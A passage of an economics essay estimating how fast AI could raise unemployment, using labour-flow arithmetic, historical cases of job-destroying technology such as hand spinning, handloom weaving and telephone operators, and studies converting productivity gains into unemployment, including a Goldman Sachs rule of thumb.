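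These values are close to current ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026) shows that 1.56 million of 163.2 million employed people, or 1.0%, became unemployed that month. Of 7.1 million unemployed people, 1.87 million, or 26%, found work. Those two rates alone give an unemployment rate of 3.5%, below the actual 4.1%, because the equation leaves out people who weren't in the labour force the month before. In October, 1.81 million of them started looking for work and became unemployed, while 1.56 million unemployed people stopped looking. Adding the net increase of 0.25 million to the separations raises s to about 1.1% and the calculated unemployment rate to 4.1%. The value of 1.2% roughly allows for this.

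Unemployment settles at 10% when s is one-ninth of f, because there are then nine employed people for each unemployed one. If f stays at 27%, s must rise to 3.0%, two and a half times its starting value. If s stays at 1.2%, f must fall by 60%, to 10.8%. Smaller changes in both can also bring unemployment to 10%, such as raising s by half, to 1.8%, and cutting f by 40%, to 16.2%.

The two routes to 10% take different amounts of time:

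| Months after the change | More layoffs (s = 3.0%, f = 27%) | Less hiring (s = 1.2%, f = 10.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| 12 | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| 24 | 10.0% | 9.7% |

Layoffs raise unemployment faster than a fall in hiring does because they can affect the 96% of the labour force that has a job. Raising the separation rate, s, by 1.8 percentage points adds 1.7 points to unemployment in the first month. A fall in hiring initially affects only the 4% who are already looking for work. It adds 0.7 points in the first month by keeping some of them from finding jobs, and its effect grows as newly separated workers also fail to find work.

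There is also a limit to how fast a hiring freeze can raise unemployment. Even if no unemployed person found a job, normal separations would add only about 1.1 points a month at first, and unemployment would take five months to reach 10%. Layoffs are not limited to that rate. In April 2020 unemployment rose by more than ten points in one month, so most of the increase must have come from people losing jobs.

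In ordinary recessions, reduced hiring accounts for more of the rise in unemployment than layoffs do. The research group Employ America compared the three recessions before the pandemic and found that layoffs increased early and soon returned to normal, while the rate at which people left unemployment fell much further and took years to recover. Hiring took until 2005 to return to its earlier level after the 2001 recession, and until 2019 after the one that began in 2007. Low layoffs are therefore weak evidence that unemployment won't rise.

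This matters for Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. If firms use AI instead of hiring new workers, the first people affected will be those leaving education, many of whom have never had a job and so aren't counted in the separation rate. Unemployment would probably rise more slowly than after mass layoffs, and by less overall if some of them stopped looking for work.

### Why unemployment falls so slowly

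The flow equation explains why layoffs raise unemployment faster than a hiring freeze, but not why unemployment rises faster than it recovers. If s and f returned to normal when unemployment was 10%, the equation implies that unemployment would fall to 4.4% within a year. At the recovery pace Hall and Kudlyak found, that fall takes about eight years. Dupraz and colleagues found the same problem in a standard model of hiring and job search, where unemployment rose 3.4 points a year and fell 3.6, both too fast and at nearly the same speed.

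Part of the explanation is that many new jobs last only a short time, so a laid-off worker may go through several, with spells of unemployment in between, before finding a stable one. Each of these jobs counts as a success in the monthly job-finding rate. Adding short-lived jobs to the model, along with more persistent shocks to employers' demand for labour, slows both the rise and the fall of unemployment, to about 2.2 points a year.

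Rigid wages explain why unemployment rises faster than it falls. When labour becomes more valuable to employers, they mostly raise wages, but when it becomes less valuable, they seldom cut wages and mostly cut jobs instead. When Dupraz and colleagues assumed that wages could rise freely but not fall, their model produced bursts of layoffs at the start of recessions. Unemployment in the model rose by 2.7 percentage points a year and fell by 1.5. Both figures are higher than the real ones, but the gap between them is about right.

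In the model, workers facing dismissal can't keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, because a firm has to pay all its workers the same wage. Saving a few jobs would require cutting everyone's pay, and the majority whose jobs are safe would refuse. Unemployed people can't easily offer to replace current workers for less either, because finding an employer takes time and money. Data on actual pay are consistent with some rigidity. Among people who stayed in the same job, the share whose pay had not changed for a year rose in every recession between 1997 and 2019.

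In the model, a shock is anything that makes labour less valuable to employers, and workers can't move between occupations. The same mechanism could apply if AI made some kinds of work much less valuable. Rigid wages would lead employers to lay workers off sooner. Inflation would soften this effect by reducing the real value of a wage that stays the same in dollars.

Hall and Kudlyak's companion paper puts more weight on high unemployment itself. Employers hire less because recruiting becomes more expensive when many people apply for each job, some of the unemployed become harder to place, and lenders are slow to relax the strict terms they adopted in the crisis. As evidence, they calculate that the workers who lost long-held jobs in the recession that began in 2007 were too few to explain the extra unemployment between 2009 and 2014. People who had kept their jobs through the crisis, or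 had not yet started work, were also more likely than usual to become unemployed. If Hall and Kudlyak are right, a short burst of layoffs caused by AI could keep unemployment high for years after AI stopped eliminating jobs.

### What caused the largest rises

Most of the ten episodes began with a fall in spending, a financial crisis or both. In the Depression, demand collapsed and thousands of banks failed. Hall and Kudlyak attribute the recession that began in 1981 to a sharp tightening of monetary policy. They attribute much of the severity of the recession that began in 2007 to the financial crisis. Finland and Sweden borrowed heavily during property booms in the 1980s, then kept interest rates high to defend their currencies as the booms ended. Finland also lost much of its trade with the Soviet Union. Spain's construction industry collapsed when credit became scarce, and Greece sharply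 cut public spending and raised taxes during its debt crisis.

The recession of 1973–75 followed a jump in oil prices, which raised costs and left people with less to spend on other things. The 2020 recession was caused by COVID-19 and the restrictions and caution that followed. Unemployment rose in East Germany because of a political decision to join its economy with West Germany's very different one almost overnight.

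None of these rises began with a new technology. Similarly, *Business-Cycle Anatomy* (Angeletos, Collard and Dellas, 2020) uses American data to rule out technology shocks as the main driver of business cycles in general. Technology may still cause an occasional recession, and it may have caused smaller rises than the ones listed here. But none of the largest known rises is a precedent for a new technology such as AI raising unemployment by ten points within a few years.

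East Germany is the closest parallel to job losses from AI. Its workers lost their jobs partly because West German firms could make better goods with better equipment, and the change was sudden and affected most industries at once. However, West German firms had used that equipment for years, and much of the damage came from the exchange rate and wage increases. East German workers could also move to West Germany, a much larger economy that was still hiring. Moving for work would be harder if AI reduced the demand for labour everywhere.

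## How fast technology has eliminated jobs

New machines have wiped out whole occupations, including some of the largest of their time, yet American unemployment statistics show no spike from these losses like those of 1975, 2009 or 2020. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Even a large occupation is a small share of all jobs, and most have taken decades to disappear. A simple rule connects an occupation to the national figure:

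points added to unemployment per year ≈ share of employment × fraction of the occupation's jobs lost per year × fraction of those workers who stay unemployed

Suppose an occupation employs 2% of all workers and loses 10% of its jobs in a year, and 30% of those who lose their jobs are still unemployed a year later. These losses would add 0.06 percentage points to the unemployment rate (2% × 10% × 30%). If all the occupation's jobs disappeared in one year, the increase would be 0.6 points.

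Setting the fraction who stay unemployed to one gives the maximum yearly increase in unemployment, which would occur if nobody found other work, retired or stopped looking. The yearly increases add up only while people stay unemployed. If everyone finds a job within two years, unemployment stops rising after two years even though the occupation keeps shrinking. The fraction who stay unemployed is the hardest part of the rule to measure, and it varies widely between cases.

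### Spinners and weavers in industrial Britain

Around 1770, spinning yarn by hand was probably the largest source of work in Britain outside farming. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that it employed about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, nearly all of them women. Spinning machines driven by water and later steam helped raise output per worker more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, and by the 1830s factories had entirely replaced hand spinning. In 1851 these factories employed less than 1% of the population, and men and boys held more than half of the jobs.

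Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider relied on more than 200 written sources. Around 1770, the travel writer Arthur Young found work for women widely available. In 1834, a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes about work for women. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work and 14% reported none. More than 40% of the places in both surveys had spinning around 1770, and none had it by the 1830s. Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the effects on households from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s.

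If about half the population worked, spinners were roughly 16% of workers. Losing those jobs over fifty years would have added at most 0.3 percentage points a year to the unemployment rate. That is slow, but the losses accumulated because many of the women had no other work to move to. If a third of the jobs were never replaced, about 5% of workers would have ended up without work. A modern unemployment rate would not have counted the women who gave up looking for paid work.

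Some historians argue that women left paid work by choice, and many economists, including the Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr, doubt that technology has ever caused large and lasting unemployment. The parish replies suggest that women did not leave by choice, since respondents described a lack of work and several blamed the end of spinning without being asked about it. But the replies can't isolate the effect of the machines, because Britain's population roughly doubled between the two surveys and many more people were competing for farm work as well. Schneider also calls the case atypical because the occupation was so large and its productivity rose so fast.

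The same machines created a boom in weaving, because someone had to turn the cheap yarn into cloth. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, traces the rise and fall of the cotton handloom weavers:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 71% |
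| 1845 | 60,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 100% |

Weaving added about 200,000 jobs in forty years, less than a third of the number that spinning lost, and many of the new jobs went to men. In the best years, weavers earned two or three times as much as a labourer. Allen argues that these high wages made it worth developing a power loom, which then destroyed the trade.

Hand weavers' pay collapsed well before their jobs disappeared. Between 1820 and 1832, power looms went from weaving a tenth of the cloth to more than half, but the number of hand weavers fell by only 5%. Output of cloth roughly doubled, and the weavers kept working for much less money. An unemployment rate would have shown very little of this in the 1820s. Around 1770, a building labourer and a hand weaver had earned similar pay, but by the middle of the nineteenth century the labourer earned three or four times as much.

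The fastest loss of jobs came between 1835 and 1845, when 128,000 weavers left the trade. Britain had roughly seven million workers, so this loss was at most about 0.2% of the workforce a year.

Low pay can also delay the adoption of machines. Irish linen weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s because their labour was too cheap for power looms to be profitable. Manufacturers adopted the looms after the famine reduced the population and wages rose. Employers today seldom cut wages, so a similar technology would probably eliminate jobs sooner and lower the pay of the remaining workers less.

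Wages also grew slowly across Britain as a whole, and it took about two generations for most workers to see much of the benefit of economic growth. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen reported that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%. In a later paper, he attributed the period's poverty to the destruction of handloom weaving and other hand trades. In Lancashire, building labourers' real pay rose steadily, farm labourers' hardly changed, and weavers' collapsed. Historians dispute how much of the national gap between output and wages was due to machines, because these decades also brought long wars, poor harvests and rapid population growth.

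Mechanization did much less harm to workers in a later British case, bootmaking. Between 1851 and 1911, the English industry lost 152,000 craft jobs to machines and gained 144,000 new ones, according to a paper by the economic historian Hillary Vipond (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, 2026). Few existing bootmakers lost their work; the craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. In a doctoral thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, Vipond (2024) concludes that the speed of adoption determines which workers are harmed. When machines spread slowly, older workers can keep what remains of the old trade, and young people have to find other work.

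### American farming

The share of American workers who were farmers or farm labourers fell from more than 40% in 1880 to about 3% in 1970. Deming, Ong and Summers calculate in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024) that the decline was steady, at about four percentage points a decade. Steam-powered threshing machines spread from the 1860s, and from the 1910s tractors completed the change. Farm output kept growing, but people spent a smaller part of their income on food as they got richer, because they need only so much of it.

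Even if none of the displaced workers had found other work, farming's loss of four points of employment share a decade would have added only 0.4 points a year to unemployment. The true figure was far lower. The country's workforce was growing so fast that the number of farm workers kept rising until about 1910, so for those thirty years farming lost share without losing jobs overall. After that, many of the people who left farming were farmers' children taking a first job elsewhere. They often had to move to a city, a hardship that employment figures don't measure.

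### Telephone operators

The best evidence on what happens to individual workers comes from American telephone exchanges. In the 1910s, operators, almost all of them women and most under 26, connected nearly every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then began installing equipment that let callers dial for themselves. Switching an exchange over took a few minutes and ended most of the local operators' work at once.

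AT&T converted cities to dial telephones at different times, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses those differences to measure the effects. Lawrence and Lowell, for example, are similar Massachusetts mill towns ten miles apart, but AT&T converted Lawrence in 1924 and Lowell in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the conversions from company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They then used complete census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare changes in 261 converted cities with changes over the same years in about 2,600 others.

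After a conversion, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50–80%. Existing operators were hard to trace because women often changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to link about 27,000 of them to the next census. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

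Ten years after the first census, operators from converted cities were eight percentage points less likely to still be operators. Those who had been over 25 were about seven points less likely to have any job, while the effect on younger women was smaller and less certain. Among those who still worked, the conversion pushed roughly one in ten into a lower-paying occupation. Most young women of the period left paid work within a decade anyway, which limits how large these effects could be. Workers who expected to stay for life would probably have suffered more.

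Women who reached working age after the conversion did much better. The share of young white American-born women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job barely changed. More of them became secretaries and waitresses, including in industries that had not employed such workers before. Their occupations paid about 1% less on average. But the estimate for total employment has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so total employment could have fallen by as much as operator employment did. New work replaced fewer of the lost jobs where the Depression had weakened demand.

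Nationally, the effect was tiny. The telephone industry had 182,000 operators in 1930, in a labour force of about 50 million. Dismissing all of them on one day would have raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. A government survey published in 1933 followed 78 displaced operators in two cities and found 51 of them working a year later. Even if the other 27 (35%) were all unemployed, the same rate among all 182,000 operators would have left unemployment only about 0.13 points higher after a year. The industry actually lost 29,000 operators between 1930 and 1940, or less than 0.01% of the labour force a year, while other employers added 18,000.

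Yearly job losses stayed low because the technology spread slowly. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone operators' work that machines could do in the 1880s. Machines were at first no cheaper than operators, but became worthwhile as the network grew and manual connections got more complicated. Elevators were also slow to be automated. Self-service elevators existed in the 1920s, but the number of elevator operators rose to 114,473 in 1950 and fell to almost zero only by 1990, according to *False Alarmism* (Atkinson and Wu, 2017), a study from ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation.

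### The 1930s dispute over machines

Many people blamed machines for the mass unemployment of the 1930s. John Maynard Keynes had popularised the term "technological unemployment" in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He meant unemployment caused by savings in labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour", and he expected it to be temporary. Others thought it was permanent. In the United States, Technocracy, a movement of engineers and their followers, argued that machines had made the existing economic system unworkable. Many economists replied that money saved through machinery gets spent on something else, which creates jobs there, but they disagreed about how long this would take.

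Judging by the telephone figures, machines could explain very little of the Depression. Automating one of the most common jobs for American women could have added at most 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate, which rose by almost 22 points. AT&T also slowed its investment in dial equipment during the 1930s, which would be surprising if a wave of automation had caused the slump. When wartime spending revived demand, unemployment fell to 1.2% in 1944, even though all the machines were still in place. Most of the unemployed clearly had not become unemployable, though machines may still have displaced some workers in the 1930s.

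The fear that machines will eliminate jobs has returned several times. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson created a commission on automation, which proposed a guaranteed minimum income. Deming and his coauthors note that the expected job losses never came and that a larger share of people have jobs now than then, though much of that increase reflects more women taking paid work. In 2013, two Oxford researchers estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within "a decade or two". *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, from Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that the country had 22 million more jobs eleven years later. The two decades don't end until 2033, and the researchers estimated how many jobs were at risk, not how many would be lost. But forecasts based on what machines could do have repeatedly overestimated how soon employers would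 use them.

### Manufacturing after 2000 and the China shock

American manufacturing employed about 17.3 million people in 2000 and 11.5 million in early 2010. Part of that loss came from competition with Chinese imports, which grew very quickly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. This was a trade shock rather than a technological one, but it is useful here because economists have measured its speed and local effects unusually well, and because a factory worker loses the same job in either case.

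*The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, is the standard study of competition from Chinese imports. They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries faced heavy Chinese competition with those whose industries faced little. An industry already in decline for other reasons might also attract imports, which would make imports look more harmful than they were. To avoid this, Autor, Dorn and Hanson predicted each area's exposure from the growth of Chinese sales to eight other rich countries.

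For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with a job fell by about 0.8 percentage points. Unemployment accounted for only about 0.2 points of this, and the rest came from people leaving the labour force.

Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Price (2016) estimated that Chinese competition cost 2.0–2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, including losses among suppliers and local businesses. That is about 0.13% of employment a year. If 30% of the people affected were unemployed, the shock added roughly 0.04 percentage points a year to the national unemployment rate. In 2007, after manufacturing had lost more than three million jobs from all causes, the national rate still averaged 4.6%.

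The same rule gives a very different answer for a single town. Suppose furniture factories employ a fifth of a town's workers and close half of those jobs in five years. Unemployment could then rise by at most two points a year, as fast as in an average recession, and no national recovery would follow to help the town. Workers can move away, but few did when imports from China grew. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment and incomes were still lower in the most exposed places in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in imports had levelled off. Losses can also fall on a particular group of people, as they did with the telephone operators. Local employment of young women held up, but operators over 25 were less likely to have a job at the next census.

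The table gives the ceiling for each of these cases. The yearly loss is the average over the period, as a percentage of the jobs at the start of the period. For farming, it is the fall in farming's share of employment.

| Case | Share of workers at the start | Loss per year | Most it could add to unemployment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| British hand spinners, 1780–1830 | about 16% | 2% | 0.3 points |
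| British handloom weavers, 1835–45 | 2.7% | 7% | 0.2 points |
| US farming, 1880–1970 | just over 40% | 1% | 0.4 points |
| US telephone operators, 1930–40 | 0.4% | 1.6% | under 0.01 points |
| US elevator operators, 1950–90 | 0.2% | 2.5% | under 0.01 points |
| US manufacturing, 2000–10 | 13% | 3.4% | 0.4 points |

Unemployment rises by 1.9 percentage points a year in an average American recession, and even the highest ceiling is less than a quarter of that. The occupations that shrank fastest were small, and the largest one shrank slowly. A technology that affected many occupations at once could break this pattern, because together they would make up a large share of employment even if each was small.

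Eliminating jobs faster can also raise the fraction of workers who stay unemployed, because replacement jobs take time to appear. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, built a model in which existing businesses need time to expand after a new technology lowers their costs. In the model, a sudden gain in efficiency immediately cuts total paid hours by 4.6%, while the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only about 0.25%. Hours don't fall if businesses can expand instantly. Some new jobs also come from firms that don't exist yet. American firms that began hiring in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs by 1998.

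### How fast the mix of occupations has changed

Individual cases could give a misleading picture if historians mostly study the dramatic ones. Deming and his coauthors avoid this by measuring change across all occupations since 1880. They sort jobs into 20 groups, calculate how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, and add up the absolute changes to get a total they call "churn". Sales jobs, for instance, fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment between 2012 and 2022, which added 1.7 percentage points to churn. Business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which added 1.4. Because one group's gain is another's loss, churn counts every shift twice.

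By this measure, the most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970. Farming lost more than 13 points of employment share, and transport occupations fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways. Together the two lost about 0.7 points a year. Yet unemployment averaged only 4.9% in 1970, because offices, construction firms and professions kept hiring. The fraction of displaced workers who stayed unemployed must have been very small.

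Churn was lowest from 1990 to 2017, even though that period included the spread of the internet and the China shock. By then farming had few workers left to lose, and blue-collar work declined no faster than farming had. But churn misses a lot of disruption. It is zero if a factory closes in Ohio and another opens in Texas, or if a worker moves to a worse job in the same occupational group.

Atkinson and Wu had reached a similar conclusion in 2017 with data going back to 1850. They measured churn by adding the jobs gained in growing occupations to those lost in shrinking ones, then dividing by total employment at the start of the decade. Churn was above 50% in 1850–70 and about 10% in the fifteen years to 2015. This measure rises whenever the workforce grows, even if the mix of occupations stays the same, so the figures for the nineteenth century, when the workforce grew fast, are probably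 too high. The contrast is smaller when only the jobs lost in shrinking occupations are counted, with losses in the fifteen years to 2015 at about 70% of those in the first half of the twentieth century.

Atkinson and Wu also judged, occupation by occupation, whether technology had caused each change. They concluded that it had directly eliminated more jobs than it created in every decade. Higher productivity made up the difference by leaving people with more to spend, which went mostly to the work of existing occupations. These judgements are subjective, but they match what happened after telephone operators lost their jobs, when much of the new work was in offices and restaurants.

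This calm may have since ended. Deming and his coauthors found that churn between 2010 and 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Scientific and technical jobs grew from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024, growth in low-paid service jobs stalled, and office support jobs shrank by 22% in a decade. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% to 5.7% of employment between 2013 and 2023, losing a quarter of their share. Because total employment was growing, the number of retail sales jobs fell by less than a tenth, or 850,000. That loss equaled at most about 0.06% of total employment a year.

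Part of the acceleration comes from the choice of dates. A twelve-year period gives employment shares more time to change than the decades it is compared with, and churn from 2010 to 2019 was among the lowest on record. The jump therefore depends heavily on the years around the pandemic, which moved many people between jobs for reasons unrelated to technology. Most of the jump also came too early for generative AI to have caused it, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

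## Converting a productivity gain into a change in unemployment

Many forecasts about AI start with a productivity gain for the whole economy rather than the loss of particular occupations. To convert that gain into a change in unemployment, a forecaster needs a conversion factor, the number of percentage points that unemployment rises for each 1% gain in productivity.

If output per hour rises 1% and customers buy the same amount as before, employers need about 1% fewer hours of work. Unemployment would then rise by at most about one percentage point, for example from 4% to about 5%. It would rise that much if employers cut jobs rather than shortening the working week and everyone who lost a job kept looking for another. If customers buy 1% more, employers need as many hours as before, and if they buy 2% more, employers have to hire. The change in unemployment therefore depends on how quickly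 spending catches up with what the economy can produce.

### Separating technology from the business cycle

Raw productivity figures can't show how fast spending catches up, because recessions and booms also change them. When orders fall, firms keep many workers they expect to need later. These workers have less to do and machines run fewer shifts, so output per hour falls even though the technology is the same. When orders return, productivity rises again without any new technology. Fast productivity growth could therefore coincide with falling unemployment even if every new technology destroyed jobs.

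Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, got around this by assuming that only technology can change labour productivity permanently. A burst of spending might raise output per hour for a year or two, but the effect would fade. Galí used a statistical model of productivity and hours to identify permanent changes in productivity, and treated those as changes in technology. Hours fell persistently after an improvement in technology, while other kinds of shock moved hours and productivity in the same direction. Most of the results held in a majority of the G7 countries.

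The method's weak point is its assumption that only technology can permanently change output per hour. A tax change that permanently alters how much machinery firms buy would also do this, and the method would count the effect as technology.

*Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (Basu, Fernald and Kimball, 2004) measured technology more directly. For 29 American industries between 1949 and 1996, it estimated how much output growth came from using more labour, capital, energy and materials, and how much came from working people and machines harder. Because nobody records effort, the paper used hours per worker as a proxy for how hard people and machines were working. This can work because a firm that needs more from its staff tends to lengthen the working week, quicken the pace and add night shifts at the same time.

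New technology can change how many workers a firm uses, which would distort these estimates. To avoid this, Basu and colleagues relied on workforce changes that followed oil price rises, military spending and Federal Reserve decisions, none of which should depend on that year's inventions. They attributed the remaining growth to technology, and this part varied about half as much as ordinary TFP growth.

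In the year technology improved, hours fell sharply and output barely changed, because falls in hours, effort and machine use roughly cancelled the gain from better technology. Part of that decline was people working less hard, which doesn't add to unemployment. Hours recovered strongly the next year and kept rising the year after, while output grew fast. In the long run, a 1% improvement in technology raised output by about 1.5% and left hours close to where they had started.

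The correlation between technology and hours in the same year was −0.48. Squaring it gives 0.23, so technology can account for less than a quarter of the yearly variation in hours.

Basu and colleagues favour an explanation based on slow-moving prices. If firms don't change their prices and customers spend the same amount, firms sell the same quantity, and those with better technology need fewer people to produce it. After a 1% improvement in technology, prices gradually fall, by about half a percent in the first year and 1% in total. Customers can then afford more, and firms hire again. A central bank could bring the rehiring forward by cutting interest rates at once, but central banks usually take a long time to recognise that technology has improved. In support, Basu and colleagues cite Marchetti and Nucci, who applied the same method to Italian firms and found that better technology reduced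 the use of labour and other inputs only at firms that were slow to change their prices.

### The main challenge to the result

*What Happens After A Technology Shock?* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson, 2003) accepted Galí's assumption about the long run but found that hours per person rise after an improvement in technology, where Galí had found a fall. They differ mainly in how they treat slow drifts in hours. Galí used changes in hours from one period to the next, which removes any drift. Christiano and colleagues used the level of hours per person, and argued that the usual treatment of the drift had produced the apparent fall.

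Using levels can also distort the estimated response of hours to technology. Productivity grew fast before 1973, slowly for the next two decades and then faster again, and hours per person in American business were also higher before 1973 than after. This shared slow pattern can show up in the estimates as a quick response of hours to technology. In *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and the Contractionary Effects of Technology Improvements*, Fernald allowed average productivity growth to shift between periods and found that hours then fall sharply at first, whether the model uses levels or changes in hours. *Measures of Per Capita Hours and Their Implications for the Technology-Hours Debate* finds the same result after adjusting hours for ageing, schooling and government employment.

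In *The Response of Hours to a Technology Shock* (2004), Christiano and colleagues also tested an early version of the direct measure of technology and again found that hours rose. Basu and colleagues repeated the test with their revised measure and found that hours fell under both treatments, though the result was only marginally significant under one.

On balance, this evidence favours a short fall in hours followed by a full recovery. But the result reverses depending on how researchers treat slow trends, so a forecaster should leave some probability that the conversion factor is zero, or even that unemployment falls.

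### Why fast productivity growth has often come with low unemployment

Over longer periods, by contrast, faster productivity growth has coincided with lower average unemployment. *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024) found this pattern across American business cycles since 1948. Output per hour grew 3.0% a year between the peaks of 1960 and 1969, and unemployment averaged 4.7%. In the cycle that began in 1973, productivity grew 1.2% a year and unemployment averaged 6.8%. In the late 1990s, productivity growth sped up as businesses adopted the internet, and unemployment fell from 5.6% in 1995 to 4.0% in 2000.

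These comparisons don't establish that faster productivity growth lowers unemployment. There are only a dozen cycles, and other forces could have driven both measures. The oil shocks of the 1970s probably hurt both productivity and jobs, and strong demand in the 1990s gave firms reason to hire and invest. Bivens and Zipperer also found no systematic link between a cycle's productivity growth and the change in unemployment from one peak to the next.

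The short-run fall in hours is compatible with the long-run pattern because Basu and colleagues measured what happens when technology improves faster than average. If productivity grows 3% a year for a decade, firms, workers and the central bank come to expect it, and spending grows at about the same rate. Steady growth of 3% therefore needn't cause any unemployment, while a jump from 1% to 3% might cause some for a year or two.

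Spending also moves jobs between industries. Bivens and Zipperer cite estimates by Autor and Salomons in which a 1% productivity gain in one industry cuts employment there by about 0.1%. The extra income creates almost as many jobs elsewhere, and lower prices help the industries that buy from the more productive one, so total employment rises slightly. This offset requires enough total spending and other industries that still need more workers. Bivens and Zipperer argue that governments and central banks can always supply the spending. The technology studies suggest that this doesn't happen within the first year, though it probably can over several years.

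### Goldman Sachs's rule of thumb

Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong wrote in *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) that labour-saving technology typically raises the American unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point of technology-driven productivity growth. The effect tends to disappear after two years. Briggs said in a 2025 episode of the bank's podcast, *AI Exchanges*, that unemployment rises over the year following the productivity gain.

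Briggs and Dong present the rule as a historical regularity. Neither the article nor the podcast gives the years it covers, the method for separating technology from the business cycle, or a margin of error. The timing matches what Basu and colleagues found, which is mildly reassuring. A 0.3-point rise in unemployment is also plausible alongside the fall of about 1% in total inputs that Basu and colleagues found, since some of that fall was in effort and machine use, and some people who lose jobs stop looking for work.

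Goldman's forecast for AI follows roughly from the rule. The bank expects AI to raise labour productivity by about 15% once firms have fully adopted it. Spread over ten years, that is 1.5 points a year, which implies 0.45 points of extra unemployment (1.5 × 0.3). If half of each year's effect lasts into the following year, the total is about 0.7 points. Goldman's published forecasts were 0.5 points in August 2025 and 0.6 in March 2026.

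In June 2026 Goldman switched from estimating how many people are unemployed to estimating how many lose their jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*. It now estimates that each 1% gain in productivity raises job destruction by 0.5–0.6% over two years. That figure must be a share of all jobs, because multiplying 0.6% by 15 gives the 9% of workers, or 15 million people, whom Goldman expects AI to displace. Its previous estimate was 6–7%. Briggs still expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point at its peak, because he assumes that the losses will be spread over ten years and that most people will find new work within a year.

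### A gain of one point and a gain of five

Suppose unemployment is 4.0%, the labour force is 170 million, and AI adds either one or five points to productivity in a single year, on top of normal growth.

| | 1-point gain | 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment after a year, by Goldman's rule | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Additional unemployed people | 0.5 million | 2.6 million |
| Unemployment if the same gain comes every year | about 4.5% | about 6.3% |
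| Upper limit after one year, if customers buy no more | 5.0% | 8.6% |

The third row assumes that half of each year's effect lasts into the next year. The last row repeats the arithmetic from the start of the section and assumes that the entire fall in hours comes from job losses.

For the one-point gain, the rule and the upper limit differ by less than a point, so an error in the rule would matter little. For the five-point gain they differ by three points, and past data are little help in estimating where in that range unemployment would land. In the series that Basu and colleagues built, technology growth had a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of 1.5 percentage points a year. A five-point surprise would be more than three times as large. The rule describes how the economy absorbs small improvements. Using it for a large one assumes that five times the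 gain displaces five times as many people and that they find work just as quickly.

That second assumption looks doubtful, because so many more people would be competing for vacancies. Monetary policy could also run into a limit. If prices fall by half a percent in the first year for each 1% gain in productivity, a five-point gain would take 2.5 points off inflation. The Federal Reserve aims for inflation of 2%, so prices would fall outright. The Fed could respond by cutting interest rates, but it can't cut them far below zero.

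The rule could also overstate the effect. In the data Basu and colleagues used, business investment fell when technology improved, because firms needed less equipment to meet the same sales. AI has so far increased investment. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) reports that construction jobs connected to data centres have increased by 216,000 since 2022. Households that expect AI to make them richer might also spend more before the productivity gains arrive.

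According to *Don't expect an AI job apocalypse*, from the newsletter fasterplease, Goldman estimated in January 2026 that unemployment would rise by about 0.6 points at its peak. The rise would be 1.2 points if firms adopted AI faster or if AI displaced more workers than past technologies did, and 2.4 points if both happened. Each change doubles the estimate, so these scenarios appear to extend the same proportional relationship without testing whether it breaks down.

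Briggs has also said that unemployment would rise by 2–2.5 points if AI displaced 7% of workers over one to three years. Spread evenly over three years, 7% is about 2.3% a year, so his figure fits three years better than one. If all 7% lost their jobs within a few months, unemployment could briefly rise by much more. His estimates leave out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most human work, and he warns that only a few past technologies are comparable to AI. The rule is therefore a reasonable starting point for an extra point or so of productivity growth a year, but a poor one for the growth Amodei describes.

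### When recessions raise productivity

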